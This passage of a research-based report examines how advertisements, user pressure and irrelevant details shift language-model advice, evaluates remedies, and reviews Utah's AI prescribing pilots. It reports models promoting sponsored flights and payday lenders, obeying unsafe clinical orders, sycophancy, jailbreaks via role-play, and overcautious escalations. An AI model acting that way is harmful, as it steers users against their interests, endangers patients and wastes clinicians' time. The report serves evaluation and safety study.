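Advertisements are easier to remove, because the company that inserts them knows where they are. Mount Sinai's advertising experiment in effect tested removing them, and the models chose the promoted drug less often when the same case came without the advertisement. According to ConsumerAffairs, the researchers want developers and health systems to keep promotional content separate from clinical advice. Labels alone aren't enough, because the advertisements in the experiment already had them. Separation doesn't cover promotional text that a model finds on the web.

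Users can sometimes protect themselves by asking the model to compare the options. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had 12 models act as the assistant on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one for $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. In the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

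This probably works because a table puts the two prices side by side, and a similar flight at twice the price is hard to recommend. Two drugs that work equally well may have no difference that obvious, and a table about them could repeat the advertisement's claims. The remedy also requires the user to suspect a problem. In another test, researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user in financial distress asked for help. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues think only safety training can help in that case.

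The team's first attempt at the flight experiment also shows how a faulty grader can make a remedy appear to work. The model that graded the answers had a word limit too low for it to finish, so it returned blank verdicts. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when earlier research had led the team to expect about 65%.

### Telling the model what to ignore

An instruction is easy to add, but models don't always follow it. Gibson and colleagues told their models to focus on clinical considerations, and the models still shifted towards the patient who was a caregiver.

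Instructions had a larger effect in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which compared the advice that six models gave different users about quitting smoking. The models mentioned prescription drugs to teenagers and adults at different rates. An added instruction narrowed this gap in every model, by 25 to 62 percentage points (43 on average). It also shortened Grok 4.3's answers from 622 words to 296, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the model had been instructed to include them.

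Some of the gap may have been appropriate. Regulators have approved these drugs mostly for adults, so a good doctor would also discuss them differently with a 15-year-old. An instruction to treat all ages alike could remove a difference that should be there.

A warning in the prompt can also make models less likely to repeat false information. Medical Economics (2025) describes a Mount Sinai trial in which six models received 300 cases containing made-up diseases, lab values or clinical signs. The models repeated or built on the false details in 66% of cases without a cautionary prompt, and still did so in 44% with one.

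### The safety-reminder trial

The largest trial of an added instruction comes from the same hospital system and appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, after a preprint in March. It tested unsafe instructions, not irrelevant details, so a model that obeyed was responding in the wrong way to something relevant. The preprint, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), describes requests such as operating without consent or skipping a follow-up blood test to reduce workload.

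The team used 501 written cases and 100 cases based on real discharge recommendations. Each case offered four actions, two harmful and two safe. Some versions added pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor, a threat or a claim that colleagues had already complied. Some also contained a reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with patient safety. Twenty models produced about 10.1 million answers in total.

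The table gives the share of harmful choices. The two pressure rows for written cases are calculated from the response counts in the supplement, Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*.

| Cases | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Written cases, all versions | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Written cases, no pressure | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Written cases, order from a superior | 11.5% | 7.5% |
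| Discharge cases, all versions | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| Discharge cases, no pressure | 44.4% | 22.0% |
| Discharge cases, order from a superior | 48.6% | 26.2% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of cases. With equal numbers of written and discharge cases, the rate would have fallen from about 29% to 16%.

Pressure from a superior is the closest thing to an irrelevant detail in this trial, because an order doesn't make it safer to skip a blood test. In the written cases, such an order raised the harmful rate by 1.9 points without the reminder and 0.9 points with it. In the discharge cases, it raised the rate by 4.2 points with or without the reminder. The reminder made models less likely to carry out unsafe requests in general, but it didn't reliably reduce the effect of who was asking.

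The reminder also came close to giving away the answer, because it recommended verifying or escalating, which was often the safe option. In the written cases with an order from a superior, the share of answers that were escalations rose from 27.5% to 41.1%. Only about 4 of those 13.6 percentage points came from harmful choices. The rest came from the other safe option, which usually meant carrying out the right step directly. In a hospital, many of the extra escalations would therefore interrupt someone about a case that the model would have handled safely without the reminder.

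The team ran every combination ten times. Market Business News reports that 80.4% of these ten-run groups gave the same category of answer throughout, and that some of the others switched between safe and harmful choices. The answers in a consistent group could all be harmful. Ten safe answers don't prove much either, because a model that makes the harmful choice 5% of the time in a given case still has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of giving ten safe answers.

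The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. Market Business News describes all of them as open-weight, but the preprint also lists proprietary ones. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, the researchers see the reminder as one safeguard among several and want developers to repeat such tests after every model update.

### Training on pairs that should get the same answer

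Instructions leave the model itself unchanged. Consistency training changes its weights, using pairs of inputs that differ only in a detail it should ignore. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to a model's habit of agreeing with the user. The basic method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and save its answer.
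2. Add a cue to the question, such as the user saying they prefer a particular wrong answer.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the question with the cue.

A second method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. It minimizes

loss = average of ‖h(question with cue) − h(clean question)‖²

where h is the list of activations at one layer and position, and the average covers all layers and the closing stretch of text that both versions share. Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations would help. They copied the activations from the clean question into a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the version with the cue. It then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

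Both kinds of training made five Google models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, less likely to adopt the wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The test questions came from a different collection than the training questions, so the models hadn't just memorized answers. But both collections used the same kind of cue, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to ignore a user's opinion would also ignore an advertisement.

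This method trains the model to repeat its own answer to the clean question, which may be wrong. If the model would tell the woman with melanoma to look after her rash at home, training would teach it to say the same when her message has typos. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistently unsafe, and warn that it might learn to ignore too much. In a related experiment, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse dangerous requests disguised as role-play or hidden among harmless ones. On one test, such disguises succeeded 2.9% of the time, down from 67.8%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. A medical model trained to ignore an alarmed tone might similarly discount a patient who has good reason for alarm.

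*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by labeling when a detail matters. The team, most of them at Meta, worked with domain experts to develop rules for judging whether race or gender affects what a correct reply must contain. They then built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labeled each pair by those rules.

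They first found that a standard training method can improve replies overall but widen the differences between demographic groups. In this method, a reward model trained on human preferences scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model was itself biased, giving the same reply a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male.

For pairs where race or gender shouldn't matter, one of their remedies adds a penalty:

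penalty = ½ × (μ − μ′)²

Here μ is the average score of the replies to one prompt and μ′ is the average for the other. If replies about a man average 6 and replies about a woman average 5, the penalty pushes the two averages together. But the replies about the woman may be just as good, and the reward model may add a point whenever the prompt mentions a man. So in a refined version, the researchers rewrite the replies about the man to refer to a woman and score both sets under the woman's prompt. If the rewritten replies now also average 5, there was no difference in quality to correct. If they still average 6, the woman was getting worse replies.

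Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences while preserving overall quality, and that the models still adapted their replies when race or gender was relevant. Their trial has the best design of these because it checks for both stability and appropriate change. The methods would not necessarily help with drug advertising, because the penalty compares the scores of replies, and two reasonable drugs may score the same. A model could then switch from one to the other after every advertisement without penalty.

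All of these remedies require someone to decide in advance what is irrelevant, whether by designing a questionnaire, writing an instruction or labeling training pairs. Researchers who blocked attention heads from reading distracting text also had to decide this. The decision can be difficult. A user's opinion should carry no weight on a multiple-choice exam, but a patient who says "I think it's the new tablets" is often right. Mistakes about relevance are also easier to find with some remedies than with others. An auditor can spot a missing symptom by comparing a filtered message with the original, but a model trained to discount hedging leaves no record of what it ignored.

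### Why voting can make a shift worse

In voting, the service asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, so nobody has to list irrelevant details. This reduces run-to-run variation, but it can also amplify the effect of an irrelevant detail.

Suppose a model has to choose between drug A and drug B. It chooses B 40% of the time without an advertisement and 60% of the time with one. If p is the chance of B in one run, the chance that B wins a vote of n runs, for odd n, is

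P(B wins) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n.

| Runs in the vote | B wins without the advertisement | B wins with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 29.6 points |
| 15 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 57.4 points |
| 101 | 2.1% | 97.9% | 95.8 points |

With a vote of 15 runs, the advertisement raises B's chance from 21% to 79%, almost three times the original shift. Voting makes the model give its usual answer more reliably, and here the advertisement changes which answer is usual. If the advertisement had raised B's chance in a single run only from 10% to 20%, A would have remained the usual answer, and B would have had less than a 1% chance of winning the vote with or without the advertisement. Voting therefore reduces the effect of irrelevant details when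 the model clearly favors one answer, but increases it in close cases, where the effect is already largest.

Voting would change nothing in the four combinations where the advertisement moved the drug from never chosen to always chosen. Lowering the temperature has a similar limitation, since it also makes the usual answer more likely. Medical Economics reports that a lower temperature did little to reduce errors in the 2025 trial with invented details.

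### Sending disagreements to a person

A service can also run each case in two versions, one as the patient wrote it and one with a possibly irrelevant detail changed, and refer the case to a physician if the decisions differ. Someone still has to choose which details to vary, but they don't have to be sure the details are irrelevant. If removing "maybe" changes the advice, the word may have misled the model, or it may reflect real doubt about a symptom. A physician can call the patient to find out which. If a detail is certainly irrelevant, such as an advertisement, the service can use the decision made without it and skip the referral.

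Voting makes a real shift easier to tell from noise. In the example of the two drugs, a single answer given with the advertisement disagrees with one given without it 52% of the time, but two answers given without it also disagree 48% of the time. When each answer is instead a vote of 15 runs, these rates become 66% and 34%.

A model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a case. If it misses a stroke in both versions of a message, for example, it would never trigger a referral. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which tests three versions of each of 300 cases, therefore measures both whether all three get the same answer and whether that answer is correct.

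The main drawback is how much physician time this takes. In the invented typo example from the start of this report, the majority answers to the clean and misspelled messages disagreed 12.6% of the time, and would have disagreed 5.4% of the time without any typos. At the 12.6% rate, a service with a million messages a month would refer 126,000 of them to a physician. At five minutes each, those referrals would take 10,500 hours a month, the full-time work of about 66 physicians.

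Checking more details increases the number of referrals. Suppose a service tests nine details, each of which changes the decision in 7% of cases. It would refer 7% of patients if every detail changed the same cases, and 48% (1 − 0.93⁹) if the changes were independent. The true figure would probably be closer to 7%, because cases near the model's decision threshold are sensitive to many details. A service could make fewer referrals by referring only serious disagreements, such as whether a patient should stay at home or come in, and by using a fixed rule to choose between equivalent drugs, such as picking the cheaper one.

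## What AI prescribing in Utah has and has not shown

In Utah, AI systems now make prescribing decisions for real patients. A state program temporarily exempts companies from some of the usual rules so that officials can see how well the companies' products work. Under it, the New York startup Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla Health, another New York company, has offered new prescriptions for acne since October 5, 2026. Physicians review every decision at first and fewer later. Such reviews find common errors much more easily than the rare ones that an irrelevant detail might cause.

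### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and compares them with data from Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions patients have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case, passing the decision to a physician.

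Otherwise the AI interviews the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists eight topics for the interview: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, allergies, and current symptoms. The AI then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

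The drug list has about 190 entries, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine lab monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache medicine.

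Under the original agreement, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy. They would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals mostly for blood pressure pills would reveal little about antidepressants. It is less clear how many renewals will be reviewed in the second step, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in that phase.

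*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's 12 months ended in October. As of early December, the state doesn't appear to have announced an extension or allowed any group of medicines into the second phase.

### How Nolla prescribes for acne

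Nolla's system has a harder task, because it must both assess the condition and choose the treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire that takes 10 to 15 minutes and photograph their face from five angles. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to pick a drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

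Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, keep some patients out of the automated process. The system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

| Physicians' checks | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
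| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients, under the original agreement | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that two physicians review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. To advance, Nolla must reach the required patient count, agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, and miss no hard stops.

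Both conditions are weaker than they look. If the true rate of agreement were 93%, the system would still reach 95% on 100 cases about 29% of the time. The strength of the hard-stop condition depends on how many patients meet a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 do and the system catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Made-up patients would be a much better test, because a tester can create as many pregnant applicants as needed.

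Nolla tested its system before the launch. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, as saying the testing covered more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives the company's own figure of over 96% agreement with doctors. No results from Utah patients appear to be public yet, but the launch was only two months ago.

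### Five months of renewals

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. The physicians judged 31% of the escalations to be overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

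| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87 |

Overall, the AI agreed with the physicians in about 85% of cases. A system that renewed everything would have agreed with them in about 74%, assuming the physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the overcautious escalations. The AI was therefore doing more than approving every request. But the physicians had reservations about 258 of the 1,000 requests, and the AI recommended renewal for 65 of those, about a quarter.

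Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and doesn't give the number of cases. The company has an interest in high agreement, and its physicians may also share an idea of what an acceptable renewal looks like. The figures may still be accurate. Doctronic also reported that 31% of escalations were unnecessary, which suggests it wasn't publishing only flattering numbers.

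A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, but not those the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. If each physician had asked for more information in a random 9% of cases, that figure would have been 99% (1 − 0.09²). It was lower because the second physicians also had doubts about roughly a third of the disputed renewals, far more than 9%. The renewals that both physicians questioned probably had something in common that should have led the AI to escalate them.

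Doctronic's result would meet Nolla's 95% standard by the 97% figure but not by the 91% figure.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical licensing board, reports that the clinicians who reviewed the AI's decisions agreed with it as often as with each other. That is a sensible standard for a task on which good physicians differ. However, the reviewers judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness because of how a patient phrased an earlier answer, the reviewer would see no mention of dizziness in the record, even if the patient had it.

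The safety record so far is good but short. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Physicians were approving every prescription, so this record can't show what would have happened without them.

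The state has also started an independent review. Its results don't appear to be public as of early December.

### What 250 reviews can find

Suppose that an irrelevant detail, such as a particular way of hedging, appears in 1% of renewal requests and flips 20% of those decisions. If the decisions would otherwise have been right, the detail causes errors in 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% of all requests. The probability that 250 reviews contain no such error is

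(1 − 0.002)²⁵⁰ = 0.61

The physicians would therefore have a 61% chance of never seeing the problem, even if they recognized every error in front of them.

Finding no errors at all in 250 reviews would still leave room for a fairly high error rate. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which 250 clean reviews in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 0.012, or 1.2%

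That would allow up to 12,000 errors a year in a service that handles a million renewals annually. An earlier study by Doctronic found no clinical hallucinations in 500 urgent care visits. By the same calculation, this result rules out a rate above about 0.6%, at least for visits like those.

In practice, detection is harder than this because the physicians already disagree with about 9% of recommended renewals for other reasons. In 250 recommended renewals, they would disagree with about 22, give or take 4 or 5, so a detail that added half a disagreement on average would be undetectable. Even in 10,000 reviews, the detail would add only 20 disagreements, which is less than the ordinary variation of about 29. The extra disagreements would reach twice the ordinary variation after roughly 80,000 reviews.

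Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines helps somewhat. If there are nine groups and the detail affects them all equally, the 2,250 reviews have about a 99% chance of including at least one of these errors. But a physician reviewing that error would see only a questionable renewal. Nothing in the record would show that the decision would have been different without the word "maybe".

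The effect takes longer to discover in later phases. If the service handles 10,000 renewals a month, the detail will change the decision in about 20 of them, and a 10% sample will include about two of those. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, including all 20, but that model would read the same text, so the detail might affect its judgment too.

Adding the detail deliberately would reveal flips with far fewer requests. A tester could take 250 requests and compare the decisions with and without the detail. At a flip rate of 20%, about 50 decisions would change. Even 20 requests would give the tester almost a 99% chance of seeing at least one flip. In ordinary use, physicians would have to review about 25,000 requests to come across 50 flips, and they still wouldn't know which decisions the detail had changed.

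The test would also have to run the unaltered requests twice to measure how often decisions change when the request doesn't. If 5% of decisions changed, this variation would account for only 12 or 13 of the changes. Doctronic already has suitable material, because its agreement requires a log of every decision point. Testers could take past requests, remove the names, add typos, an anxious tone or an unrelated complaint, and run them again.

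Neither the state nor the companies appear to have published a test of whether irrelevant details change the AI's prescribing decisions. The closest is an outside report on deliberate attempts to manipulate Doctronic's system, which found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. But typical users make typos and mention irrelevant details, and a system that resists deliberate manipulation could still change its decisions in response to them.

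Even with an overall error rate of 0.2%, patients who always write in the way that causes the errors would face a 20% risk of one at every renewal. Some of these errors would be harmless escalations.

### Physicians can miss errors too

These calculations assume that physicians recognize a wrong decision when they see one. But in the experiment on acute respiratory failure described earlier, a biased model's predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, so physicians don't reliably catch an AI's errors.

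If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the chance of finding no sign of the hedging problem in 250 reviews rises from 61% to 78%. Finding no errors in those reviews would then rule out only error rates above about 2.4%, twice the earlier limit.

Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the AI's renewals and 31% of its escalations, so they weren't approving whatever it suggested. But these figures don't show how many wrong decisions the reviewers missed. The state could measure that by adding requests with known errors to the review queue, such as a renewal for a patient whose record shows a new drug interaction. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50 of these errors, their approval of the other renewals would be much stronger evidence that those renewals were correct.

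Reviewers may also become less careful over time. A physician who has approved hundreds of correct renewals in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. As the AI improves and errors become rarer, reviewers may find them harder to notice.

### How a short drug list and fixed questions limit the harm

The strongest safeguard in both pilots may be how little the systems can do. In the advertising experiment, an irrelevant paragraph led models to recommend a different drug. Doctronic's AI can't do that, because the prescription already names the drug and dose. An irrelevant detail can only change whether the AI renews the prescription or escalates the request.

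The first kind of error takes up some of the patient's time and a few minutes of a physician's. The second can be dangerous, for example if a patient on a blood thinner has started bleeding. Doctronic's system currently tends to escalate, so many of the requests near its threshold are probably ones that a physician would renew anyway, and a flip on one of those does little harm.

This could change as the company makes the AI less overcautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Moving the approval threshold would help patients whose renewals the AI now delays unnecessarily. But the close cases, which an irrelevant detail is most likely to flip, would then include more patients who really need a physician. A test done before the change would therefore not cover the system after it.

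The drug list limits the harm a wrong renewal can do. Three more months of an unsuitable prescription will usually do less harm if the drug is a cholesterol pill than if it is flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The list still includes some drugs that need monitoring. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a recent blood test on file and see a physician at around day 90.

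For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed asking patients a fixed set of questions before every refill. The questions would cover unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stool, neurological symptoms, use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and any recent or planned procedures. If a patient answered yes to any of them, the request would go to a physician.

As with the structured questionnaires described earlier, ticking "yes" next to "unusual bruising" has the same effect whatever the tone of the patient's other answers. But if the patient types "a bit of bruising, maybe from gardening" and a language model decides whether that counts as a yes, the hedging can again affect the decision.

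Fixed questions also can't cover everything a patient might mention. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, points out that patients sometimes mention a headache or rash during a renewal. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. The rash may be irrelevant or the most important thing in the conversation, and no list of questions can settle that in advance. Escalating every new symptom would be the safest rule, but it would also lead to more unnecessary escalations.

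Doctronic's AI has access to a patient's record of filled prescriptions, but not necessarily to their lab results, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. According to the memorandum, this missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their medical records but not requiring it, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

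Better records would help the AI catch a failing kidney or a new pregnancy. They would also add years of notes about sprained ankles and old coughs. In the X-ray experiment, irrelevant reports like these misled weaker models but barely affected the strongest ones. The useful facts are probably worth the extra irrelevant notes, but anyone who adds records to the system should test it again.

Nolla's drug list limits harm in a similar way. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and that some of the drugs are available without a prescription. An irrelevant detail could change which of the eight drugs a patient receives, but the consequences would usually be minor. The short list gives less protection if the patient's spots aren't acne.

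Photographs add other irrelevant details, such as lighting, makeup and the type of phone. The diabetic eye disease models described earlier varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, so Nolla's system would need a test on photographs of the same face taken with different phones.

The results from such narrow tasks don't carry over to prescribing in general, because Doctronic's AI doesn't choose the drug and Nolla's chooses from only eight.

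### The dispute over the pilots

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The 11 members who signed argued that each refill requires a new assessment, because the dose may need adjusting or the patient may have developed side effects. They warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

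The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the AI does assess each patient, that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

That answer is good for the first phase, but not for the later ones, when prescriptions will go out before a physician sees them. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, objected to those later phases and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. The five-month data don't meet that standard, because the company's own physicians supplied them.

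The board also assumes that physicians assess patients carefully at each refill, but often they don't. According to the state's memorandum, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. An AI that asks eight sets of questions every time might do better than a hurried physician. In January, Oskowitz went much further and called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor" (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). The pilot can't support that claim because it hasn't compared patients' health with and without the AI.

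Relations have improved since then. The state and the board now have a joint working group, and Nolla met with the board before its pilot began. A physician chosen by the board oversees Nolla's prescription reviews.

Supporters mainly argue that AI prescribing would improve access to care. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app and about $50 a month for its custom-mixed medicines. A dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

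The health benefits could be large too. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals can prevent only some of those deaths, since people also forget doses or stop taking drugs because of side effects. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the medicine. About three months in, the state reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. To get that evidence, it would need to compare how often similar patients run out of medicine with and without the service.

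Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argued in a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract leaves Doctronic's responsibility for injured patients unclear. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's published rules now require malpractice insurance or self-insurance and prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability.

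Proving that an irrelevant detail caused an injury would still be hard. The patient would have to show that the AI would have decided differently without the detail, which requires access to the same version of the system. Requiring old versions and the decision logs to be preserved would help.

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes or expands an approved product with less scrutiny than it first received. Both companies hope to expand. Pavelle wants to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 medicines used for diabetes, and Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13. Either change may be reasonable, but the evidence from cholesterol pills and adults' acne wouldn't cover it.

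Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't opposed to AI prescribing, but he supports a licensing system that would hold medical AI to standards like those for human doctors. Utah is considering a version of this, with a supervised period that its slides call a "digital residency". An AI would need a different licensing exam from a physician's, though. The exam should include pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, which would reveal problems that an ordinary exam would miss.

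The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has stayed out of the dispute. In January it told Politico that the issue was outside its purview, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signaled no plans to intervene. It could still do so, because Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones.

For now, that leaves most of the checking to the state. In October it announced a network of outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). For the acne and physical therapy pilots, the state's published rules already provide for independent auditors to examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards. Those auditors could test whether irrelevant details change the AI's decisions, without exposing any patient to a wrong prescription.
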